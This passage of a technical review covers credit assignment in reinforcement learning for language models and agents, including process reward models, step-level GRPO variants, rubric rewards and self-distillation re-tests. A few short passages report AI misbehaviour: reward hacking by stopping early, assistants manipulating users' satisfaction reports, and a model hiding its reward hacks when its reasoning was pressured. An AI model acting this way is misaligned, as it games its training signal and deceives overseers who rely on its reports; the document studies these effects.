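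Murphy (2026), in *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL*, illustrates the same problem with two actions that both complete a goal, though one traps the agent in an unproductive state. If the value calculation stops when the goal is complete, the two actions seem equally good. Zabounidis and colleagues avoid this by letting later rewards count towards earlier skills. Their agent learns not to rush towards iron ore if that would leave it with low health beside an enemy.

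### Edits that helped locally

Gallego audited 152 candidate edits from rounds 15 and 16, nine of which the coding agents had kept. For 15 modules from round 15, Gallego compared each edit's effect on reaching the next floor with its effect on reaching the last one. The rank correlation was −0.71, so the edits that helped most with reaching the next floor tended to help least with reaching the last. Three variants for floors 3 and 4 raised arrivals at floor 5 by about eight percentage points without a clear gain at floor 8. Another edit reduced arrivals at floor 3 by 1.85 points but raised arrivals at floor 8 by 4.33.

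Fifteen modules are a small sample, and several were variants of one another, so the exact correlation means little. But the pattern continued in round 16, where nineteen candidates improved some local measure and none clearly raised final arrivals. One of them, a brief detour to light up the surroundings, reduced damage for a short time but lowered final arrivals. Two edits from later runs also improved a local measure without helping in the end:

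- A planner for finding water halved the time the agent spent awake without any, but reduced final arrivals by 2.34 points because it sent the agent past guarded water.
- A goal of making better armour succeeded in 60% of attempts and changed final arrivals by only 0.01 points over 8,516 paired continuations. The new piece sometimes replaced iron armour instead of filling an empty slot, and making it could use up the diamonds for a better pickaxe.

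Testing an edit once could also mislead. Of fifteen edits that seemed to help when the program used them once, nine helped less or did harm when it used them every time they applied.

These findings seem to conflict with the success of rounds 11 to 13, when pass rates to the next floor guided the work and final arrivals rose 36-fold. A likely explanation is that the early program failed so often on every floor that almost any way of getting further was an improvement. By round 15, the agent's health, equipment and remaining time mattered more. The audit covers only that later period, so it doesn't show that next-floor scores are a poor guide early in development.

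Reaching the last floor is only a subgoal if the aim is to win. The improved predictions and safety filter raised arrivals there from 30.18% to 36.23%, but victories over the final boss fell from 5.71% to 3.27%. Gallego later had the coding agents work on victories directly, changing only the program's behaviour on floor 8. Victories rose from 8.94% to 28.37%, and the program reached the last floor in the same 1,034 worlds as before.

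### Three controls

Gallego ran three further searches to test whether the coding agents needed these kinds of feedback.

One search restarted from the end of the first stage with the same set-up and token budget as round 11, but its instructions gave only the goal of reaching the last floor. The coding agent came up with pass rates per floor by itself within 75,000 tokens. Its program reached the last floor in 1.46% of worlds, compared with 4.74% for round 11. Another search restarted from round 14 without the idea of goals that span floors. The coding agent kept dividing the work by floor, and its program reached the last floor in 21.78% of worlds, compared with 28.08% for round 15.

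For the last control, a coding agent received the full method for refining goals but no working program. It used 737,000 tokens, about as many as the first ten rounds of the main run, and reached the last floor in 0% of worlds. No episode reached floor 8, so every continuation had the same score, and the agent adopted none of the 31 edits it tried.

This result shows that detailed feedback can be useless without a program that sometimes succeeds. It is weaker evidence that starting with episode outcomes is better, because the main run had reached only 0.29% after the same number of tokens. All three controls are also single searches. The gaps in the other two are too large to come from the choice of test worlds, but another search with the same instructions might have done much better or worse.

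### Cost and the limits of a single history

The 11.80 million output tokens include the coding agents' reasoning and the versions they rejected, but not the later work on beating the boss. Gallego doesn't give a total for simulation, but the saved states for rounds 14 and 15 alone came from two sets of 16,384 episodes. Each episode could last up to 100,000 actions, so each set could take 1.6 billion actions, more than the one billion that Matthews and colleagues allow for training in the game's main challenge. This much testing is practical because the program is fast. A later version took about 48 millionths of a second per decision, or 2.4 seconds for 50,000 actions. A physical robot couldn't be run this often or returned to an exact earlier state.

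The tests on new worlds show how well each version plays. With 2,048 worlds, the 95% interval for the final arrival rate is about 48% to 53%. The tests can't separate the contributions of each kind of feedback, because every stage started with a better program than the one before, and more tokens had been used by then. Episode outcomes were the main feedback for only about 6% of the total tokens, and round 11 alone used more tokens than all the earlier work combined. No control run continued with episode outcomes for the full token budget. The closest one had round 11's budget, but its coding agent began measuring each floor, so it no longer tested episode outcomes alone.

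The stages also reflect the judgement of Gallego, who introduced restarts, goals and belief models after diagnosing what was holding the program back, and decided when to stop. The stages were not strictly separate either. A first-stage message already suggested that the coding agent branch off from the few episodes that had reached the last floor.

No one tested a different order either. At round 10's arrival rate, about 48 episodes in 16,384 worlds would have reached the last floor, and many more would have got partway. That might have been enough to skip the stage with pass rates per floor and go straight to saved states.

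## Training a model on scores for each step

The coding agents in the Craftax run read evidence about behaviour and decided how to change the program. When researchers train a neural network, its weights are adjusted by a fixed formula that works only with numbers. A judgement about one step of an episode therefore has to become a score before it can affect training.

### Outcome and process reward models

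A reward model is a network that predicts how good a piece of behaviour is. Researchers train an outcome reward model (ORM) on finished attempts labelled as right or wrong by their result, and a process reward model (PRM) on labels for each step. Both can score an unfinished attempt. The ORM estimates the chance of eventual success, and the PRM estimates the chance that every step so far is correct. These scores can differ because a solution with two errors may still reach the right result if the errors cancel out.

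A learner can use step scores in several ways. If it adds them up and trains on the total, every step in the episode shares the credit, as with a single reward. If it instead computes an advantage from each step's own score, a good step can become more probable even in a failed episode. In expert iteration, the learner samples many candidates, keeps the one with the highest score, and trains the model to imitate it.

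In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used expert iteration to compare feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school word problems and measured how often its final answer was wrong. For each version of the model, human raters also checked 200 solutions with correct final answers for faulty steps.

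| How the model learned | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating complete human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| The same, with an ORM choosing the answer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on ORM scores | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on ORM scores | 12.7% | 3.4% |
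| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on PRM scores | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In every row, the model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem. A majority vote picked the answer in the first two rows and a reward model picked it in the others.

The first two rows have nearly the same rate of wrong answers, but the model that learned from final answers alone made reasoning errors more often. In one solution, it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct answer. The reasoning error rates are rough. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to agree that a step was faulty, and 31.7% if one rater were enough.

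The ORM was trained only on final answers, yet its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. This would explain why training on ORM scores did about as well as training on PRM scores. They warn that mathematics may be a special case because wrong steps there rarely lead to right answers. In other tasks, bad conduct can improve the result, as when an assistant manipulates users into saying they are satisfied.

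*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger model, GPT-4, with harder problems and many more labels. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and these labels were used to train a process reward model (PRM). When many solutions were sampled for each of 500 test problems, the one the PRM scored highest was correct 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the same method was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model (ORM) and 61.3% for a majority vote.

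The large PRM and ORM were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions. The large PRM, rather than people, supplied the step labels. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data, even when the large PRM also supplied the outcome labels. The step labels stopped at the first mistake, so they added information to an outcome label only when a solution was wrong, by showing where it first went wrong.

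Lightman and colleagues used these reward models only to rank finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Their experiment shows that step labels produce a better reward model, but it did not test whether a model learns better from that reward model's scores. The labelling also took a great deal of human work. The later experiments below replace the human labellers with a formula or another language model, and apply the scores to agents that act over many turns.

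### Rewarding questions that narrow the search

Nath and colleagues tested ECHO, a variant of GRPO that scores each turn separately, on a guessing task called the Clue Selector Game. Their theorem gives the error that remains when a learner receives only the return. In the game, the agent has ten turns to find a secret whole number. On each turn, it picks one of five clue-holders and asks a question. The clue-holders cover different properties of the number, such as parity or range. GPT-4o-mini, which is given the number, answers the question, and a program removes every candidate that the answer rules out.

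The main reward for turn $t$ is the share of the remaining candidates $C_t$ that the question eliminates:

$$r_t = \frac{|C_t| - |C_{t+1}|}{|C_t|}.$$

Asking whether the number is even earns about 0.5 at the start, but nothing from this term once the agent knows the number is odd. The agent also earns 0.05 for a question it hasn't asked before in the game, and 0.05 for one that suits the chosen clue-holder. It loses 0.1 for repeating a question to the same clue-holder. Finding the number earns 1, plus 0.1 for each unused turn.

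With these rewards, ordinary GRPO adds up each game's total, compares the totals, and gives every question in a game the same advantage. ECHO compares the games turn by turn. If game $g$ earns $r_t^{(g)}$ on turn $t$, its advantage for that turn is

$$A_t^{(g)} = \frac{r_t^{(g)} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of that turn's rewards over all the games still in progress.

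Suppose the first questions in four games eliminate 50, 50, 14 and 0 of 100 candidates. If we leave out the small bonuses, ECHO gives these questions advantages of about +0.97, +0.97, −0.66 and −1.29. If the fourth game had the highest total, GRPO would give its first question, which eliminated no candidates, the highest advantage of the four.

The small bonuses make this problem worse for GRPO. A new question to a suitable clue-holder earns 0.1 even if it eliminates no candidates, which offsets the 0.1 the agent loses by finishing one turn later. Asking such a question therefore doesn't lower the agent's total, as long as it still finds the number in time. In ECHO's comparison, the same question earns 0.1 on its turn, while one that halves the candidates earns up to 0.6.

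Nath and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 with each method, using the same rewards.

| Model | Found the number | New questions that eliminated nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B before training | 8.0% | 38.6% |
| After GRPO | 14.7% | 39.2% |
| After ECHO | 45.3% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without training on the game | 43.1% | 25.4% |

GRPO nearly doubled the success rate but didn't reduce the share of wasted questions, while ECHO cut that share by half. ECHO also learned faster. Over the last 100 of 650 training steps, ECHO's agents found the number in 66.1% of training games and GRPO's in 17.1%. These are averages over three training runs per method, and the difference was consistent across runs. ECHO's success rate was lower on the test games than in training, possibly because the test numbers could go up to 200, while the training numbers only went up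 to 100. In a separate comparison, success rates after 100, 200 and 300 training steps were about a third lower when the learner compared whole games instead of turns.

The agent that ECHO trained had learned something close to binary search. About 61% of its questions were about ranges, compared with 23% for GRPO's agent. If "yes" is the true answer for a share $p$ of the candidates, the question eliminates an expected share of

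$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p),$$

which is highest, at 0.5, when the question splits the candidates evenly. Asking whether the last digit is 7 has an expected value of only 0.18.

The game suits step scores unusually well. A program can calculate exactly how much each question narrows the search, which is rarely possible when an agent searches the web or diagnoses an illness. ECHO gives a question no credit for what it makes possible later, but that does little harm here because halving the candidates on each turn is a good plan for the whole game. In Craftax, by contrast, the edits that helped most with reaching the next floor often didn't help with reaching the last floor.

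Nath and colleagues also tested ECHO on CRAFT, a game in which a builder must work out a structure from three partial descriptions. The reward for a move is mainly the change in how closely the board matches the target structure. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with ECHO completed more structures than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 5, though the result comes from a single training run.

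### Scoring the conduct of software agents

In software repair, a reward based only on tests is the same for every successful run, no matter how many files the agent rereads. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds a score for how the agent worked.

For each bug, a language model writes a checklist, or rubric. It may specify which functions are relevant, what kind of change to make, how many steps are reasonable, and that the agent should avoid repeated checks that achieve nothing. A reward model then gives the finished run a score $s$ between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the rubric. It has learned to do this from pairs of runs in which one passed the tests and the other failed, or in which a judge model preferred the conduct of one. The final reward is

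$$R = \begin{cases}(1-m)\,s & \text{if the tests fail},\\ m + (1-m)\,s & \text{if they pass},\end{cases}$$

with a constant $m$ between 0.5 and 1. If $m$ is 0.7, a failed run gets at most 0.3 and a successful one at least 0.7, so good conduct can never make up for a failed repair.

The abstract of *SWE-TRACE* describes feedback on intermediate steps, but during training each completed run gets one score, and GRPO gives every token in the run the same advantage. The experiment therefore tests a more informative score for the whole run, not separate scores for each step.

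The rubric score is most useful when all the runs in a group have the same test result. With a tests-only reward, four successful runs all get 1, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. If their rubric scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the combined rewards with $m = 0.7$ are 0.97, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.79, and the advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so in a group where all the runs succeed or all fail, the rubric has its full effect even if $m$ is close to 1. The contrast between good and bad conduct can then be stronger than the contrast between passing and failing in a group where two of four runs pass, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. The formula guarantees that a success outranks a failure, but it doesn't limit how much a faulty rubric can influence training when all the runs have the same outcome.

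Han and colleagues compared the two rewards on SWE-bench Verified, starting from the same model each time. With the rubric, a four-billion-parameter model solved 38.9% of the tasks instead of 36.2%, and a 30-billion-parameter model solved 63.5% instead of 61.1%. Both used about 10% fewer tokens per task. The accuracy gains are small for this benchmark, where Bjarnason and colleagues found that identical runs can differ by at least as much. The token reduction is easier to attribute to the rubric, which directly rewards shorter and less repetitive runs.

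The same reward model does score individual steps when the trained agent is in use. The agent proposes several actions, the reward model rates each one, and the agent carries out the one rated highest. This raised the larger model's success rate from 63.5% to 71.2%, and the average time per task from 22 to 37 minutes. Making several complete attempts and choosing among them gave a success rate of 69.9% and took 64 minutes. As in Lightman and colleagues' experiment, the step scores helped select good behaviour without changing any weights.

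### Progress bonuses and loops

A bonus for progress can teach an agent to go in circles if the agent can collect it repeatedly. Suppose that on FrozenLake without slipping, the agent earns 0.1 for every step towards the goal and loses nothing for stepping away. The direct route has six such steps, for a return of 1.6 including the reward of 1 at the goal. In a failed episode, the circling policy takes 51 steps towards the goal, one from the start and 50 from square 1 to square 2. Its return is 5.1, which is higher than the direct route's.

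Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles for this reason. They show how to design a bonus that avoids the problem. The designer first gives every state $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

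With $\gamma = 1$, the bonus is simply the change in potential. If the potential on FrozenLake is −0.1 times the number of steps to the goal, a step closer earns 0.1 and a step away costs 0.1. Moving from square 1 to square 2 and back gives

$$[\Phi(2)-\Phi(1)] + [\Phi(1)-\Phi(2)] = 0.$$

The bonuses around a longer loop also cancel, because the agent ends at the potential it started with. Over a whole episode, the intermediate potentials cancel and the bonuses sum to $\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the first state and $s_T$ the last. The designer also has to set the potential to 0 wherever an episode ends, whether at the goal, in a hole or at the time limit. Every episode from square 0 then gets a total bonus of 0.6. The direct route gets 1.6 and the episodes that fail by circling or falling get 0.6, so the difference between success and failure is still 1.

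If $\gamma$ is below 1, the bonuses around a single loop may not sum to zero, but the discounted bonuses over the whole episode still sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$. The bonus therefore changes the value of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount. Ng and colleagues prove that the best policies stay the best in every environment. They also prove the converse, that any transition bonus without this form can make the wrong policy optimal in some environment.

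This guarantee covers which policy is best but not how quickly a learner finds it, and a badly chosen potential can slow learning. Ties under the original reward also remain, so the 26-step trip on FrozenLake still has the same undiscounted return as the direct route. A penalty per step would give the two routes different returns, but it would also change the task.

In ordinary GRPO, a potential-based bonus with $\gamma = 1$ has no effect. Every rollout in the group starts from the same state and gets the same total bonus, so subtracting the group's mean removes it. To benefit from the bonus, a learner has to use the separate step rewards, but it may then lose the guarantee. The progress reward in CRAFT is a change in potential, so placing a block and removing it again earns nothing overall. ECHO, however, judges each move only by that turn's reward. If the builder has to remove a correct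 block to reach a wrong one beneath it, ECHO penalises the removal and credits the later improvement to a different move.

Scores from a process reward model usually don't have the potential-based form. If every step scores 0.95, a five-step solution totals 4.75 and a 20-step solution totals 19, so a learner that maximises the total would add harmless steps. Lightman and colleagues instead multiply the step probabilities, which gives 0.77 and 0.36, so extra steps lower a solution's score in their ranking. An outcome reward model's estimate of success can serve as a potential if the learner is rewarded for the change in the estimate rather than its level. This agrees with Jia and colleagues' result on using advantages as step rewards.

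### Scores that are wrong

The calculations so far assume that the scores are accurate. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models judge steps in tasks that require several tools, such as a search engine and a calculator. People corrected the faulty steps in recorded runs, and each model chose between a faulty step and its correction. Guessing would be right half the time. The best of 16 models, o1-preview, was right 80.2% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B was right 57.6% of the time. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

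An error rate of that size could do a lot of damage if most steps are sound. Suppose 5% of an agent's steps are mistakes and a scorer mislabels 20% of steps, whether good or bad. The scorer correctly flags 4% of all steps and wrongly flags another 19%, so only about one in six of the steps it penalises is a mistake.

A scorer trained on imperfect labels can still be useful. In another *ToolComp* experiment, a language model supplied the training labels, and PRMs were better than ORMs at ranking the runs of two models, by 19% for one and 11% for the other. But ranking only selects from existing runs. Training changes future runs toward higher scores, so consistent errors in the scorer are more dangerous than random ones. Random errors tend to average out over many samples, but a consistent error rewards the same bad behaviour every time.

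In the experiment by Chen, Shi and colleagues, the software-repair model learned to exploit a flaw in a fixed formula by stopping after one turn. A model can exploit a learned step scorer in a similar way if the scorer gives higher scores to, say, confident wording or steps that restate known facts.

Step scores can also remove an incentive to cheat. An agent that earns reward for users' overall satisfaction may learn to influence what they want or report. Uesato and colleagues argue that if people instead judge each action on its own merits, later changes in the users' preferences don't affect the reward for that action. This protection disappears if the step score is a prediction of the final result, as an ORM's is.

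Scoring a model's written reasoning creates a different problem, because the model can change what it writes without changing what it does. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a case from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the rate at which the model mentioned hacks stayed about the same.

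## Training a model on written feedback, and the re-tests

An error message such as "division by zero on line 73" contains more information than a step score can, and a language model can use that information. GEPA uses such messages to rewrite a prompt, while the methods below use them to change the model's weights.

### From an error message to a weight update

Distillation normally trains one model, the student, to match the predictions of a stronger one, the teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, apply this idea to feedback in a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). On a programming task, each round has four steps:

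1. The student writes several answers to a question.
2. A program runs each answer and records what happened, such as an error message or a failed test.
3. The teacher gets the question and this feedback. It doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the student's answer token by token and gives its own probabilities for each next token.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights so that its probabilities, with only the question in the prompt, move towards the teacher's.

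If another answer in the batch solved the problem, the teacher's prompt can include that solution as well.

For a question $x$, an answer $y$ and feedback $f$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed targets, so that the teacher doesn't move towards the student and lose the effect of the feedback.

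In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `return list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so only the `+ 1` needs to be removed.

Suppose that after `range(1, n`, the student gives a probability of 0.9 to a plus sign and 0.1 to a closing bracket, while the teacher gives 0.2 and 0.8. In SDPO, a token's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. The plus sign gets $\log(0.2/0.9) \approx -1.50$ and the bracket gets $\log(0.8/0.1) \approx +2.08$. Where the feedback makes no difference, the two distributions match and the advantages are zero. The update makes the bracket more probable at this point and leaves the rest of the function almost unchanged. SDPO does this without converting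 the feedback into a score. GRPO would give every token in an answer the same advantage, and would learn nothing if all the answers failed.

Training also depends on how the teacher's weights are updated. If the teacher always uses the student's current weights, training eventually breaks down, and the best accuracy Hübotter and colleagues reached this way was 36.1%. A frozen teacher gave 48.8%, and one whose weights slowly follow the student's gave 49.3%.

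### Learning from a revised answer or a marked passage

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the model write a second answer after receiving a critique of its first. Their setting, reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF), provides the critique during training but not when people use the model. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts improved the second attempt but barely helped the first, because the model learned only to use a critique that it would not have after training.

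One of the two methods trains the model to produce the revised answer directly from the original question. Each revision's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If one of four first attempts is right and all four revisions are right, each revision gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75. Subtracting the revisions' own average instead would give each of them zero. A failed revision would get −0.25, so the reward still depends on how well the model used the critique, whereas SDPO's loss contains no reward. The other method trains the model to predict the critique. Both methods beat GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

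Another approach keeps the reward model but makes its scores more specific. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matches each phrase of a critique to the passage it refers to, then trains a reward model to write critiques and score passages. If a critique says that the second sentence of a summary contains an invented date, the penalty applies only to that sentence. On summarisation, programming and question answering, this method did better than both reinforcement learning with one score per answer and using critiques only in prompts.

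### SDPO's original results

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems. Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, reached 48.8% accuracy when trained with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

They also varied what the teacher received. Error messages and test results alone gave 39.9% after 60 training steps, a successful answer from the same batch gave 42.6%, and both together gave 48.3%. In another test, they averaged SDPO's advantages across each answer, so every token in an answer got the same value, as in GRPO. This still beat GRPO, which suggests that the content of the feedback helped, in addition to the finer credit assignment.

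On science questions and a tool-use task, the environment provided only a score, so SDPO used a successful answer from the batch as feedback for the failed ones. SDPO averaged 70.2% across two models, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, and its answers were less than a third as long on average. On one chemistry question, the GRPO-trained model wrote 5,549 tokens, used the word "Wait" 25 times, did one calculation four times, and chose the wrong option. The SDPO-trained model answered correctly in 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues took the shorter answers as a sign of more efficient reasoning.

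### The re-test on new problems

The programming evaluation had a weakness because it reused all 131 training problems. Training used half of each problem's tests and the evaluation used all of them, so the evaluation measured whether a model could solve problems it had practised on, with some new tests.

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and evaluation. They split the problems in half, trained three models for 200 steps with each method, and ran each pairing of model and method four times. The table gives accuracy after 80 steps, about where the original comparison stopped, and the change in accuracy on new problems by step 200. Answers to the practised problems are scored with the tests used in training.

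| Model | Practised problems, GRPO | Practised problems, SDPO | New problems, GRPO | New problems, SDPO | Change on new problems by step 200, GRPO | Change on new problems by step 200, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43.8% | 48.6% | 33.3% | 30.1% | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.4% | 49.2% | 36.4% | 33.9% | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 39.7% | 52.9% | 32.7% | 25.2% | +2.6 | −9.9 |

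The original result holds up for practised problems, where SDPO leads at step 80 with all three models, but SDPO trails on new problems with all three. Qwen3-14B's 0.5-point drop on new problems is small enough to be chance, but the model still didn't make the gain it made with GRPO.

Most of SDPO's improvement carried over to tests of the practised problems that were not used in training. Qwen3-8B gained 23.1 points on the training tests and 18.4 on the others. The model had therefore learned working programs rather than tricks for passing particular tests, but those programs were specific to the practised problems. It also wrote fewer distinct programs for each practised problem than the GRPO-trained model did. With longer training, GRPO overtook SDPO after about 160 steps for the two Qwen models, even on the practised problems.

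Half of 131 problems is a very small training set, so memorisation may be less of a problem with more data. But a model trained with GRPO on the same problems improved on new ones.

### Results outside the training domain

The science and tool-use results didn't have this problem, because Hübotter and colleagues kept training and test questions apart. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on each of five areas and tested it on all five to see whether training in one area harmed performance in the others.

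| Training area | Accuracy there, GRPO | Accuracy there, SDPO | Average change elsewhere, GRPO | Average change elsewhere, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 51.0% | 52.5% | +1.2 | −12.8 |
| Chemistry | 68.9% | 77.7% | +1.6 | −16.6 |
| Materials science | 76.2% | 73.5% | +1.2 | −7.1 |
| Physics | 72.4% | 73.1% | +0.9 | −12.5 |
| Tool use | 66.3% | 53.5% | −2.1 | +0.9 |

Within the training area, the averages were almost equal, at 67.0% for GRPO and 66.1% for SDPO. But training with SDPO on any of the sciences considerably lowered accuracy in other areas. Training on physics cut tool-use accuracy from 57.9% to an average of 12.5%, though the four runs varied widely.

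Part of the disagreement with the original study may come from when each group measured accuracy. Hübotter and colleagues reported the highest accuracy reached within five hours of training, while Adhinarta and colleagues reported accuracy after 200 steps. SDPO often improved quickly and then declined on other areas, so its measured accuracy depends on when it is tested.

Hübotter and colleagues had also tested whether the model lost other abilities after training on programming. Its average score on tests of instruction following, general knowledge and writing fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO. The two studies used different training tasks and different tests of what the model retained, so their findings could both be right. A small loss on general tests apparently doesn't rule out a large loss on a task close to the training task.

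### The direction of the update

A training step moves the weights in some direction $g$. If $J(\theta)$ is the expected reward on new problems and the step size $\eta$ is small, then

$$J(\theta + \eta g) - J(\theta) \approx \eta\,\langle \nabla J(\theta), g\rangle.$$

The reward on new problems therefore rises if $g$ points partly in the same direction as the gradient $\nabla J$. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two directions match, from −1 for opposite directions to +1 for the same direction.

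There is a kind of teacher for which self-distillation would pass this test on the problems it trains on. It gives each answer $y$ the probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $\beta$ is a positive constant and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The log ratio of student to teacher is then $\log Z - R/\beta$. The constant $\log Z$ has no effect on average, so moving towards this teacher means moving along the gradient of expected reward. Adhinarta and colleagues prove this and point out that earlier work on self-distillation assumes the real teacher is close to it.

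This ideal teacher raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, but a real teacher with one correct program in its prompt may favour that program over equally good alternatives. That would be consistent with the loss of variety in the re-test.

Adhinarta and colleagues checked the assumption by estimating the gradient on new programming problems and comparing it with the direction in which each method would update the model on the training problems.

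| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.121 | −0.167 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.070 | +0.013 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +0.422 | +0.062 |

SDPO was less aligned than GRPO each time, although the value for Qwen3-14B is too uncertain to interpret. SDPO's directions were also nearly identical across repeated runs, while GRPO's varied a great deal, but this consistency helps only if the directions are right.

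This test covers only a small first step from the untrained model. In Adhinarta and colleagues' mathematics experiments, some self-distilled models improved greatly even though their initial direction pointed away from the gradient. So a negative value is consistent with SDPO's failure on new problems, but it wouldn't have been enough to predict that failure.

### What the teacher does with the extra information

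Those mathematics experiments used a related method, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), in which the teacher's prompt contains a worked solution. The Qwen3 models can answer directly or reason at length first in a thinking mode. In the original version of OPSD, thinking mode is on for the teacher and off for the student, so the teacher has both the worked solution and the longer reasoning as advantages.

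Adhinarta and colleagues separated the two advantages. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions with thinking mode off. It scored 19.3% before training.

| Solution in the teacher's prompt | Teacher in thinking mode | Teacher not in thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| For the same problem | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| None | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| For a different problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |

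Thinking mode accounts for the whole improvement. Providing the right solution worked no better than providing a solution to another problem, and providing no solution worked best. The student models had learned to reason at length even with thinking mode off. Many of their answers contained the marker that closes a thinking block, even though the block was already closed.

The teacher can use a solution when it has one. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) tested this on problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in all of 12 attempts. In new attempts, the teacher solved none of them from the problem alone, but got 58.6% of answers right with the solution in its prompt. However, when teachers of three model sizes were shown the solution and partial answers that contained a mistake, they flagged only 13% to 25.5% of those answers as wrong. The teacher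 can therefore finish a problem correctly without locating the student's error, while SDPO and OPSD depend on it doing something closer to locating the error.

The solution also changed the teacher's token probabilities in every setting that Qiu and Agarwal measured, but the changes didn't reliably separate correct answers from incorrect ones. This is partly because the advantage formula measures how much the extra text changes a token's probability, and that change may reflect wording, notation or a different but equally valid method.

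In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of self-distillation in mathematics, Robert and Qader (2026) propose that extra information helps only if the student can infer it once it is no longer provided. They borrow this rule from robotics. In one driving experiment, one agent had the exact layout of the road, and another learned to imitate it from camera images. This worked because the images showed the layout.

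The same approach can fail in FrozenLake. A teacher that knew in advance how the ice would slip could safely move down from square 10 whenever that would take it to square 14, next to the goal. A student that copied the move without knowing this would slide into the hole at square 11 a third of the time.

A worked solution can have a similar effect on how a model reasons. A teacher with the answer in its prompt has little need for words such as "wait" or "perhaps", so it gives them low probabilities. A student that learns to avoid them may stop checking its work. Robert and Qader cite relative losses of up to 17% for models that normally reason at length. On this view, the short answers that looked efficient in the original SDPO study may have come with worse performance on unfamiliar problems.

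The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) found that teachers lowered the probability of such words both in a setting where training helped and in one where it hurt. When the researchers removed the loss at those words, the student used them about as often as before and its accuracy didn't improve. They tried this only in the setting where training helped, so removing the loss might matter more for models that are starting to check their work less.

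A model can also lose variety in its answers even as its average score improves. Robert and Qader describe a self-distilled Qwen3-8B whose success rate on a single attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, while its chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

### Execution feedback on KernelBench

*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) tested SDPO on a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which has 120 billion parameters. It used KernelBench, where a model writes programs for graphics processors and the reward is how many times faster they run than a standard version. Barnes trained the model directly on five test tasks and measured the share of its programs that were both correct and faster than the standard version.

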